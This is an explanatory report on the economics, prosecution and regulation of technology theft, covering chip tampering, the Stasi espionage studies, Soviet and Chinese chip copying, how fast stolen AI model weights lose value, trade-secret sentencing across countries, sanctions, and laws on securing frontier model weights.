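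Inspectors can photograph or X-ray a circuit board and compare it with one they trust. They can also check its built-in software against the manufacturer's signed copy and watch for a controller that contacts an unfamiliar address. Changes inside a chip are much harder to find, because inspectors have to strip the chip layer by layer and compare microscope images with the original design. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy reported in 2023 that they found 37 of 40 changes this way. The three they missed were on the most advanced of the four chips they tested, which was several generations older than current AI processors.

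This method destroys the chip, so a buyer can check only a sample. If a fraction *f* of a large delivery is tampered with and inspectors examine *n* items at random, the chance that they miss every altered one is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If one board in 100 has been altered, inspecting a sample of 100 boards would miss the tampering 37 percent of the time, even if inspectors recognised every altered board they saw. The figure rises to 90 percent if one board in 1,000 has been altered. Sampling is therefore useful against widespread tampering but weak against an attacker who alters a few machines for a particular customer.

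A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence is to control the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing the parts. No country makes every part of an advanced AI server, so this would take many years, if it is possible at all. Data-centre operators can reduce the risk with less effort by putting management controllers on a separate network with no route to the internet. A tampered controller could still damage its own server, but outsiders would find it much harder to send it commands.

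### The Supermicro dispute

The most famous claim of tampering during manufacture appeared in Bloomberg Businessweek in October 2018. The magazine reported that a Chinese military unit had planted tiny spying chips on circuit boards for Supermicro, an American server maker, at factories in China. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that the two had discovered the chips in 2015. The report relied on 17 unnamed sources. Supermicro's shares fell about 40 percent in a day.

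All three companies denied the story in unusual detail. Apple said it had never found malicious chips in its servers and suggested the reporters had confused the story with an infected driver on a single Supermicro server in 2016. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. Joe Fitzpatrick, a hardware security specialist whom the magazine had quoted by name, later said the story closely matched hypothetical attacks he had described to a reporter.

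Supermicro hired an outside investigations firm, which tested a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Testing a sample can't rule out a few altered boards, but Bloomberg had described tampering on a larger scale, and many security teams had examined their own servers by then. In 2021 Bloomberg published a longer article, citing more than 50 sources, on US investigations of Supermicro products. Supermicro denied that account too. Bloomberg has not retracted either article, but in eight years nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

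## How much a thief gains

To measure how much a thief gained, investigators would have to compare its progress with the progress it would have made without the theft. Companies accused of stealing don't publish the records needed for this comparison, and most are also hiring, buying machines and doing their own research, which makes the effect of the theft hard to separate. Ding's files can't be used to measure a gain either, because Zhisuan never built anything with them. The best evidence comes from East Germany, whose spies kept a catalogue of what they took.

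### The East German catalogue

The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, recorded the date, source and keywords for each piece of technical information its informants sent from the West. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Glitz and Meyersson used these records to estimate how the spying affected East Germany's economy. They matched 151,627 items to 16 industrial sectors. About 100,000 of the items concerned computers and electronics.

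They then calculated each sector's total factor productivity in both Germanies, meaning the output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain:

*A* = *Y* ÷ (*K*⁰·³³ × *L*⁰·⁶⁷)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital and *L* is the number of workers. If espionage helped, West Germany's lead in a sector should have shrunk after a large inflow of stolen information. An earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), tests this with an equation that simplifies to:

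change in ln(*A*_West ÷ *A*_East) over the next three years = *ρ* × (items received in the past three years ÷ the sector's output) + other factors

The other factors include patent applications, the size of the gap at the start, and a separate adjustment for every sector and every year. The result therefore can't come from a sector that always grew slowly or from a bad year for the whole East German economy. The estimate of *ρ* was −0.049, which means that an extra 1.4 items of espionage per million euros of output, a typical difference between sectors and periods, narrowed the gap by about 7 percent over three years.

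The Stasi may have spied hardest where it expected East Germany to fall behind or catch up, which would distort the estimate. Glitz and Meyersson tried to correct for this in two ways. They first used only the flow of information predicted from informants already in place in 1970, before the Stasi could react to later events. They also looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps because they retired or lost their jobs. Both methods gave larger effects, of −0.066 and −0.121.

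As a further check, they tested whether the stolen information predicted changes in the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which had not received it. It did not, except for a weak result in the opposite direction for Luxembourg, and one such result among 18 countries could easily arise by chance.

### How large the effect was

The 2020 study concludes that East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower in 1989 without the spying. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the gain at about 15 percent, which is the same result expressed as an increase over the level without spying (1 ÷ 0.867 = 1.15).

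The 2017 version put the effect at about 6 percent, and ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank, quotes 10.3 percent from another draft. Estimates from the same archive thus differ by a factor of two, so the evidence that there is a benefit is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

Much of the benefit came from a small share of the stolen information. Stasi evaluators rated only 2.8 percent of graded items "very valuable", and these had by far the largest estimated effect. The grades are an imperfect guide, since the 2017 version also found a benefit from items rated low in value. In later work with Glitz, which Milan Quentel presented in the Hoover Institution's *Spies* (2024), the top 5 percent of spies supplied around 60 to 70 percent of the high-value information.

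Espionage helped most in the sectors where East Germany was already close to West Germany. The estimated effect in those sectors was 12 times as large as in the sectors furthest behind, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. Engineers can use a stolen method more easily if they already understand the one it replaces.

In electronics, the Stasi's main target, espionage slowed East Germany's fall behind West Germany but did not stop it. West German productivity in the sector was 376 percent higher than East Germany's in 1972 and 416 percent higher in 1989. The 2017 version of the paper estimates that the gap would have reached 562 percent without the stolen information.

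### What happened to East Germany's own research

Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the 2017 version, one extra item per million euros of output was associated with 0.115 fewer applications, compared with an average of 0.313. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, and a company has reason not to patent something it stole. Still, the result fits the historian Kristie Macrakis's account of a country that put money into stealing technology at the expense of developing it.

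*The Seductions of Snooping* (Gudrais, 2008) reports that Macrakis considers East Germany's spying mostly futile as a way of overtaking the West. Meyersson is more positive but doesn't claim that it could have made East Germany a leader. "It's a way to keep up," he told *Science*, in an article excerpted by OODA Loop. The two views are compatible because a country can gain from theft every year and still remain behind.

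### Copying Western chips

The productivity figures leave out the details of East Germany's attempt to make memory chips. *Out of Sight* (Zatlin, 2008) describes how Gerhardt Ronneberger, a Stasi agent who ran an electronics trading company, paid the Japanese company Toshiba 25 million West German marks in 1985 for the equipment and know-how to make 256-kilobit memory chips, in breach of Western export controls. Two years later Toshiba, afraid of exposure, offered to return 95 percent of the money if the East Germans destroyed the evidence. Ronneberger broke up copies of the chip designs and bathed them in acid while Toshiba's representatives watched, but secretly kept the originals.

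East Germany had the designs and had recovered most of its money, but it still couldn't make the chips cheaply. Its factories struggled to keep their production areas clean enough, and supplies arrived late. Each chip cost more than 566 East German marks to make, while similar chips sold in Western Europe for the equivalent of 18 to 54 marks. Officials had earlier negotiated to buy 50,000 simpler chips from a South Korean manufacturer, which agreed to print an East German company's name on them. One of Ronneberger's colleagues admitted that the deal was mainly meant to save face before the country's leaders.

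The Soviet Union had a larger industry but similar trouble. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated that Soviet microprocessors were four to six years behind American ones. Many were adapted from American designs, and the Soviet version of Intel's 8086 appeared six years after the original. If a new generation arrives every three years and copying one takes six, the copier stays two generations behind however well it copies.

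Low output made the problem worse. Chipmakers learn which steps cause defects by making chips in large numbers, so the cost of each chip falls as total output grows. Suppose every doubling of output cuts the cost by a quarter. A producer that has made *n* times fewer chips than its rival then has costs that are higher by a factor of

(1 ÷ 0.75)^(log₂ *n*)

The CIA suspected that the non-communist world made 100 to 1,000 times as many microprocessors as the Soviet Union. On these assumptions, that gap would make each Soviet chip cost about 7 to 18 times as much, even with an identical design.

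Copying was less of a failure for the Soviet armed forces, which needed few chips and could pay almost any price for them. Flamm (2024), in a review of Chris Miller's *Chip War*, notes that the CIA compared commercially sold chips, whereas the best Soviet ones may have gone into military equipment. US National Security Agency engineers were impressed by the circuits in Soviet bugs they found in typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow. In another assessment, included in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, US intelligence judged that Western technology was a major factor in Soviet progress in microelectronics and that using it saved a lot of money.

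Central planning caused some of these failures, so they might not recur in a country with competing companies. Miller told Big Think that American chipmakers could fund research by selling to a vast civilian market, which the Soviet Union lacked. China has such a market today, so the Soviet experience is a poor guide to what Chinese companies could do with a stolen recipe.

### Knowledge that nobody writes down

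A document records what its author thought a reader would need. Experienced engineers also know what a failing machine sounds like, which readings they can ignore and what to try first when yield drops. They leave much of this unwritten because they regard it as obvious or can't put it into words.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None of the scientists he interviewed had succeeded using written sources alone. Those who succeeded had dealt personally with someone who already had a working laser. Even Intel, which had its own documents and staff, had trouble moving processes between its factories, so it adopted a policy called "Copy Exactly", under which a new factory reproduces the old one in as much detail as possible.

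A Soviet factory in Yerevan, Armenia, produced far less than its rated capacity even though the Japanese company that built it supplied enough documentation to build duplicates. The factory made plated-wire memory, an early technology that stored data on magnetically coated wires. According to the CIA, the company handed over the factory in December 1976. It was rated at 120 million bits a year but made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5 percent of its capacity for that period. The CIA attributed the shortfall to poor Soviet metals. The technology was also on its way out, and the Japanese company itself stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976.

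Hired engineers can fill these gaps, but they can't remember every setting. A company therefore gains most from having the experienced team as well as the team's records. South Korean prosecutors say CXMT obtained both from Samsung.

### The Chinese memory makers

CXMT started selling DRAM in 2019, three years after it was founded, and was making the newer DDR5 type by the end of 2024. This is much faster than the Soviet or East German record, but the stolen recipes may not have been decisive. CXMT also had billions of dollars from investors and local government, bought modern equipment, and legally acquired a large archive of documents from the bankrupt German memory maker Qimonda.

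YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, is a useful comparison. It also began in 2016 with heavy state investment and experienced staff from abroad. By late 2022 it was selling chips with 232 layers of memory cells, about as many as the leading companies' chips had. Samsung reportedly licensed some of YMTC's patents in 2025, which a market leader would be unlikely to do if YMTC had merely copied existing technology. No court is publicly known to have found that YMTC stole a process recipe.

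Money, hiring and research can therefore bring a Chinese memory maker close to the leaders, so CXMT's rapid progress doesn't by itself show how much the theft contributed. Samsung's history supports this, since it entered the DRAM business in 1983 with a licence from Micron and engineers who had worked in the United States.

The stolen settings probably still saved CXMT time. They seem more likely to have saved it months or a few years than to have determined whether it succeeded, but nobody outside the company has the records to measure the effect. The East German results suggest that a company with modern machines and experienced engineers would get more from a stolen recipe than one without them.

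### How fast a stolen model loses value

Model weights need much less unwritten know-how than a chip process, but they lose value quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, after *t* years the same performance costs

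original cost ÷ 13ᵗ

The cost of buying answers similar to a stolen model's halves roughly every three months, falling about 3.6-fold in six. A thief who takes half a year to put the model into use could by then buy similar answers for less than a third of the original price.

The rate varies a lot between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. Some of the decline comes from cheaper chips and better software for running models, which would also make the stolen model cheaper to run. The 13-fold figure therefore overstates how fast the weights lose value.

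To gain an advantage, a thief also has to end up with a better model than the ones anyone can download. Epoch AI finds that the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. That is about the difference in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag may be longer than four months for some uses. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide, because developers can tune a model to public test questions.

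A lag measured in months can also make the difference in ability look small. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

Stealing a released model gives the thief an advantage over models anyone can download for free for between four and ten months. RAND estimates that a standard state operation takes about a year, so stealing one particular model seems hardly worth the effort. A state would do better to stay inside the developer's network and take each new model as it appears. Stolen training methods may stay useful for longer than a stolen model.

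### When a few months matter

A short lead could be worth far more if AI models speed up the research that produces their successors. Suppose a model makes its owner's researchers *s* times as fast. Having it for *L* extra months then yields

*L* × (*s* − 1)

additional months of progress. With a six-month lead, a model that makes research 20 percent faster is worth only about five extra weeks, whereas one that triples its speed is worth a year. The gain could also compound if each new model speeds up research further.

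Stealing a model could let a close rival keep pace with a developer that would otherwise have pulled away. The theft doesn't automatically put the rival ahead, because the developer still has the same model and probably has more chips for testing ideas.

Comparisons with open-weight models also leave out models that developers have not released. A company may hold back a model because of a particular ability, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and a thief who stole it would have something that nobody could download or buy. If the model can find unknown software flaws, the thief may be able to break into many systems within a few weeks, before their owners can fix the flaws. The thief would keep any data taken in those break-ins even after the model became obsolete.

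However, hackers can already get some of this ability from models that are free to download. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each. A stolen model is valuable to a hacker only if it can do things that the free models can't.

Stealing a released model's weights is probably not worth the effort for most criminals and small companies. But an unreleased model's weights could be extremely valuable to a state or leading developer that can use them immediately. Their value depends mainly on how much AI speeds up research, which a price index for AI answers can't measure.

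### How lawyers and governments count losses

US civil law lets the owner of a trade secret claim its own losses, any gains to the thief that those losses don't already cover, or a reasonable royalty (the price of a licence). Each can be a fair measure of something different. Suppose a chipmaker spends $1 billion developing a process, and a competitor steals some of the settings, skips a tenth of the research and sells $1 billion of chips. The chipmaker says that lost orders and lower prices cost it $2 billion in sales.

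| Method | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a licence | 2 percent of the thief's sales | $20 million |
| Research the thief avoided | A tenth of $1 billion | $100 million |
| Owner's lost profit | 25 percent of the lost sales | $500 million |
| Owner's full research cost | All of the development budget | $1 billion |
| Owner's lost sales | All of the missing revenue | $2 billion |

The highest figure is a hundred times the lowest, although everyone agrees on the facts. The last two figures are the easiest to defend in a press release, but they are the hardest to defend in court because they overstate the owner's loss. One counts the whole research budget, although the owner still has its process. The other counts the revenue from unsold chips without subtracting the cost of making them.

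In real cases, the thief's gain can also differ greatly from the victim's loss. In a dispute between the software companies Syntel and TriZetto, a jury awarded TriZetto about $285 million for the development costs Syntel had avoided, while TriZetto's lost profits were only about $8.5 million. An appeals court threw out the $285 million in 2023 because TriZetto could still use and sell its software, and Syntel had been ordered to stop using TriZetto's trade secrets.

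Valuations of the Stasi's programme differ even more. Glitz and Meyersson cite an internal estimate that it saved 75 million East German marks in research costs. Horst Vogel, who ran the Stasi's technical espionage, put the benefit at more than 1.5 billion marks a year by the end of the 1980s. Glitz and Meyersson's own 2017 estimate for 1988 was 4.6 billion euros, or 7.3 billion West German marks, and the American Economic Association reports the published study's figure as roughly 10 billion euros a year. Even if the two currencies are treated as equal, the 2017 estimate is almost a hundred times the internal one.

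ITIF says East Germany's espionage programme returned more than 500 times its cost, comparing benefits of 5.8 billion euros with spending of 11 million. The spending figure leaves out the cost of turning the information into products. East Germany put 14 billion West German marks into microelectronics alone, according to Zatlin.

### The $600 billion estimate

In 2017 the IP Commission, a private group led by former officials, estimated that intellectual property theft costs the United States between $225 billion and $600 billion a year. The estimate, one of the most quoted American figures, covers thieves of every nationality and includes counterfeit goods and pirated software, but politicians often cite its upper end as the cost of Chinese espionage.

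Trade secrets make up most of the total, at $180 billion to $540 billion. The commission calculated this range by taking 1 to 3 percent of the US economy, which was about $18 trillion, rather than by adding up thefts. The percentages came from a 2014 study by the accounting firm PwC and the non-profit group CREATe.org. That study also had no direct data on trade secret theft, and took its range from the estimated scale of other activities, including tax evasion and corruption.

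The estimate could be right by luck, but it can't show whether theft is rising or whether a policy is working. If the economy grows by 5 percent, the estimated loss does too, even if theft stays the same. Glitz and Meyersson cite a 2013 FBI figure that put the cost of industrial espionage at about $19 billion a year, roughly a thirtieth of the commission's upper estimate.

Estimates of China's gains have similar problems. Quentel's talk cites a claim that espionage saves China about $320 billion in research costs. China spent about $470 billion on research and development in 2023, so the claim implies that stolen knowledge replaced research worth about two-thirds of that total.

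According to *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, a 2018 report estimated that cyber theft cost the European Union up to 60 billion euros in economic growth, and it relied heavily on the East German study. But that study measured the thief's gain. When Glitz and Meyersson looked for a matching loss in West German productivity, they found none, probably because companies in the two countries seldom competed for the same customers. European companies do compete with Chinese ones, so their losses may be real, but they can't be calculated from East Germany's gains.

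## Prosecution, sanctions and security rules

American criminal courts also use estimates of loss, which largely determine the recommended prison term. Other countries give more weight to the kind of technology stolen and where it went.

### Sentences in four countries

The table compares one leading case from each country. The maximum is the longest prison term for a single offence under current law.

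| Country | Defendant and secret | Main offence | Maximum | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Linwei Ding, Google's AI data-centre technology | Theft of trade secrets | 10 years | One day less than 12 months |
| Taiwan | Chen Li-ming, TSMC's 2-nanometre process | Taking core technology secrets for use outside Taiwan | 10 years | 10 years in total for several offences |
| South Korea | Kim, Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process | Leaking national core technology abroad | 30 years | 6 years and 4 months |
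| Netherlands | German Aksenov, ASML and NXP files | Breaking EU sanctions on Russia | 6 years | 3 years, including for computer intrusion |

The guidelines recommended zero to six months for Ding, but a loss of more than $25 million raises the range to roughly six and a half to eight years. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had lost nothing and that prosecutors could not show he intended to cause financial harm, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). The $189,000 he must pay Google probably covers expenses that the guidelines don't count as loss, such as the cost of helping investigators.

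Prison sentences are much longer when prosecutors can estimate the financial loss from the theft. Peter Williams, a manager at the American defence contractor L3Harris, sold hacking tools to a Russian broker. Prosecutors estimated the company's loss at $35 million, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

Prosecutors in Taiwan and South Korea can charge people under laws that treat certain technologies as national assets, so a long sentence doesn't require an estimate of the company's loss. Reuters' *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026) reports that a Seoul court sentenced another former Samsung researcher to seven years in April 2026 over leaks to CXMT, ruling that the data was national core technology. The judge considered the damage to the country as well as to Samsung, according to PC Gamer's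 *We have no choice but to impose a severe punishment*.

The first court sentenced Kim to seven years, an appeal court reduced this to six, and a retrial in April 2026 raised it only slightly, to six years and four months, according to Asia Today's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*. South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered the retrial because the lower courts treated sharing secrets among accomplices as part of using those secrets. It ruled that acquiring, using and disclosing a secret are separate crimes, as Financial News' *Is Stealing Technology the End of It?* (2026) explains. Prosecutors can therefore bring more charges against a group whose members pass secrets to one another.

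Dutch prosecutors avoided the question of trade secrets in the Aksenov case by using sanctions law. WorldECR (2025) quotes a specialist who thought export control law would have worked too. Prosecutors asked for four and a half years, but the court gave Aksenov less because they had not proved that he sold the information, according to Suriname Times' *Rus die spioneerde bij chipbedrijven ASML en NXP veroordeeld*. Since May 2025 Dutch law has also allowed up to eight years in prison for knowingly passing sensitive information to a foreign government, but Aksenov was in custody by then.

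Four cases can't show which country is harshest. Ding never used Google's files, while Kim took Samsung's process to a company that was building a competing product, so their sentences might differ even under the same law. Sentences also vary within countries. *Leak of Semiconductor Technical Data to Facilitate a Job Change* (Baek, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a South Korean appeal court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK Hynix employee who had taken secrets to get a job at a Huawei subsidiary.

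### Suspects and companies abroad

The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so American prosecutors can seldom try a suspect who stays there. They were able to try Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who sought aircraft engine technology, because he travelled to Belgium in 2018 to meet an engineer from GE Aviation and Belgian police arrested him. An American judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022, and the United States sent him home in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

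Foreign companies are also hard to bring to court. The longest-running example is the case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned steelmaker, over DuPont's method for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes how Walter Liew, a California engineer, recruited DuPont employees and signed contracts worth about $28 million with Pangang companies. A court convicted Liew in 2014 and sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

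Prosecutors charged Pangang and three subsidiaries in 2012 and gave the summons to an affiliate in the United States, but the trial court repeatedly ruled that this was not proper delivery. The dispute helped prompt a change in the federal rules in 2016. The companies then argued that they were immune as part of a foreign state. An appeals court rejected one version of this argument in 2021 and another in 2025, when it held that state ownership and control alone do not make a company immune.

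The trial began on 7 July 2026. Six days later the Justice Department dropped the charges and gave up the right to bring them again. It gave no reason. During the case the government had disclosed FBI interview notes that it had earlier said did not exist. David Ryan, a lawyer quoted in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ's Midtrial Dismissal* (2026), called this "a pretty significant unforced error". But he cautioned against assuming that the error caused the dismissal, because agents' formal reports usually contain the substance of their notes.

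Former prosecutors told the Daily Journal that such a late withdrawal is exceptionally rare (*DOJ's midtrial exit from Pangang case raises questions, former prosecutors say*, 2026). Whatever the reason, the case shows how badly delay can hurt a prosecution, since some of the alleged thefts were more than 20 years old by the time a jury heard about them. The appeal rulings still stand, so prosecutors should need less time to bring the next state-owned company to trial.

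### Victims who stay silent

Prosecutors also need the company that lost the secret to explain in court what made it valuable, but many victims prefer to keep a theft quiet.

This silence weakens deterrence more than short sentences do. If a thief has a 5 percent chance of being convicted and would then serve ten years, the expected punishment is six months. With a 20 percent chance, it would be two years, without any change in the law. People also seem to respond more to the risk of getting caught than to the length of the sentence, as the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review of research on crime.

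### Sanctions and export blacklists

Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* points out that sanctions can reach people whom American courts cannot. The main legal basis for these sanctions is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which President Biden signed in January 2023. It covers foreign people and companies that knowingly engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft poses a serious threat to US security, foreign policy or the economy. It also covers those who give the thieves significant support.

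The president must freeze the US assets of individuals who meet this test and bar them from the country. For companies, the president chooses at least five measures from a list of 12, including bans on loans, exports and investment. The president can waive sanctions in the national interest.

The law went unused for three years. Its first targets, on 24 February 2026, were the Russian broker Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Operation Zero had bought Williams's stolen hacking tools. The Treasury sanctioned Zelenyuk's network on the same day under an older executive order on cyberattacks, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*.

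The October sanctions on Ding's company, Zhisuan, and its alleged backers bar Americans from investing in them or buying significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The ban has little effect on Zhisuan, which Ding's lawyers say is defunct. It could hurt MiraclePlus, an investment firm that might want American money, and lead other investors to ask founders where their technology came from.

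An export blacklist can do more damage to a chipmaker than prosecution. American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled technology to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and the department usually refuses one. The department added Fujian Jinhua to the list in October 2018, days before prosecutors announced charges over Micron's secrets. American equipment makers withdrew their engineers, and Jinhua's plan to mass-produce DRAM stalled. A judge acquitted the company in 2024, but that did not remove it from the list, because the department needs only to consider a company a risk to national security or foreign policy.

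### Whether sanctions deter theft

Jinhua shows that a blacklist can disable a company that needs American machines. The best evidence on whether it discourages others comes from 2015, when the United States threatened to sanction Chinese companies that profited from hacking. Shortly afterward, the American and Chinese governments made their agreement on commercial hacking. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported far fewer successful intrusions by Chinese groups than two or three years earlier.

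The threat of sanctions may have helped, but FireEye found that the decline in attacks began in mid-2014, before the United States had created the sanctions. American prosecutors had just charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and China later reorganised its armed forces. Both may also have contributed to the decline. Any effect of the threat had faded by late 2018, when American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

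It is too early to judge the newer law because only two rounds of sanctions under it are known. Sanctions probably matter most to companies that need American customers, investors or equipment. A state intelligence service needs none of these, and sanctions can push a blacklisted chipmaker to look harder for technology it can no longer buy.

### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative to prioritize cases of Chinese economic espionage and other national security threats. It soon included many cases against academics accused of hiding Chinese funding or positions from universities and grant agencies. These cases were often about incorrect forms and involved no allegation that anyone had stolen a secret.

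*MIT Technology Review* compiled a database of 77 cases in December 2021 because the department had not published a full list. About a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. The conviction rate was low partly because some cases were still in progress and some suspects had remained in China.

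Several cases against scientists did collapse:

- In July 2021 prosecutors dropped charges against five researchers accused of hiding ties to China's military. One of them, the cancer researcher Tang Juan, was days from trial when documents including an FBI analysis raised questions about the case, The Nation (Thailand)'s *U.S. drops cases against five researchers accused of hiding ties* (2021) reports.
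- In September 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, after a jury had failed to agree.
- In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, after learning that he had not been required to disclose the Chinese affiliations at issue.
- In July 2024 an appeals court overturned the last conviction of Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas.

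The initiative also had some success against industrial espionage. Xu was convicted and UMC pleaded guilty while it was running, but prosecutors lost the case against Jinhua, which the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024) identifies as part of the same programme. Prosecutors did much better in cases with evidence of stolen technology than in cases based on information missing from a form.

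There is reasonable evidence that the China Initiative frightened scientists. In a survey of 1,304 academics of Chinese descent in the United States, Yu Xie and colleagues found that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country (*Caught in the crossfire*, 2023). People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, and those who had thought about leaving may not have left. But researchers at Stanford found that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by 75 percent after the initiative began, with about two-thirds going to China.

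The pandemic, anti-Asian violence and better-funded Chinese universities may explain some of that increase. Still, a policy meant to keep American technology out of China could have led experienced scientists to move there and take their knowledge with them.

Matthew Olsen, then head of the Justice Department's national security division, ended the China Initiative in February 2022. He said he had found no decision driven by racial prejudice, but that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception of bias. He still defended the need to pursue Chinese espionage, and the department made that work part of a wider strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. His reply addresses prosecutors' motives better than the weak cases, since an unprejudiced prosecutor can still charge an innocent person.

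The House of Representatives voted in September 2024 to create a similar programme, but the Senate did not pass the bill. The department had apparently not formally revived the initiative by early December 2026. Ryan saw no sign that dropping the Pangang case was part of a wider retreat.

Prosecutors have continued to bring some cases of the kind critics objected to. In 2025 they charged three Chinese researchers at the University of Michigan over shipments, mostly of tiny worms used in research. The researchers spent more than three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in February 2026. Defence lawyers said the Chinese government had intervened, according to NDTV's *How Beijing Rescued 3 Chinese Scientists Jailed For Smuggling "Worms" In US*.

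### What AI developers must protect

Prosecutions and sanctions come after a theft. California, New York and the European Union have begun to regulate what AI developers do beforehand.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Published July 2025; EU enforcement from August 2026 |
| What developers must protect | Weights of unreleased frontier models | Much the same as in California | Models that could cause large-scale harm, and the hardware that holds them |
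| Against whom | People inside or outside the company | Much the same as in California | Insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and other attackers the developer expects |
| Who checks | The public can read the security plan; the attorney general enforces it | A new office in the financial regulator; the attorney general enforces the law | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

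The main duties in both state laws apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California requires these developers to publish and follow a plan that covers how they secure unreleased weights. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply by promising modest protection and delivering it. Promising more increases a company's legal risk, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the plan vague.

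California requires developers to report unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, only if it results in death or injury, so they would not have to report a spy who quietly copied a model. Signatories to the EU code must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it.

The EU code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. The fines come from the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models whether or not their developer has signed. Following the code is one way to show compliance.

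METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers, based mainly on the code. Its security measures include encrypting unreleased weights, limiting unmonitored access and protecting against insiders. METR proposes RAND's SL3 for a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself, but stresses that the code does not prescribe this level.

The code exempts a model if a more capable one is available for anyone to download. Open-weight models have been catching up so quickly that the duty to protect a particular model may last less than a year.

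### Federal proposals in the United States

No general federal law requires American developers to secure their models against theft, but the defence authorisation act of December 2025 directs the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys. This gives the government influence over developers that want military contracts, though a company can avoid the requirements by not selling to the Pentagon.

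Another bill, introduced in the House that month, would sanction people and companies for a pattern of significant intellectual property theft in the Chinese industries where they operate. The Lobby News records no votes on it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. It could punish distillation only if the government can treat distillation as theft, which courts have not settled. The White House has promised to share intelligence about distillation with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, The Next Web reports. That could help the companies find fraudulent accounts, but it doesn't require them to act.

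### The case for mandatory standards

The main economic argument for mandatory standards is that a developer bears only part of the harm if someone steals its model. Suppose a security measure lowers the chance of theft by Δ*p*. If a theft would cost the developer *L* and everyone else *E*, the measure is worth its cost

to the developer, if cost < Δ*p* × *L*

to society, if cost < Δ*p* × (*L* + *E*)

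For example, a security measure might cost $100 million and cut the chance of theft from 10 to 5 percent. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, the measure saves the developer an expected $50 million, so the developer has no financial reason to pay for it. If the theft would also cost others $3 billion, the total expected saving is $200 million and the measure is worth its cost. A $1 million fine would barely change the developer's decision, but a fine of 3 percent of turnover could, since it would reach $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

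The argument depends on *E*, which nobody has measured. *E* may be small for most released models but very large for an unreleased one that finds unknown flaws in widely used software, because the harm would fall on everyone who runs that software. The argument therefore supports strict rules for a few models much better than strict rules for all of them.

The law could instead make developers pay for harm done with models stolen from them. But victims of a cyberattack would struggle to prove that the attackers used a stolen model, and the harm could exceed what the developer can pay.

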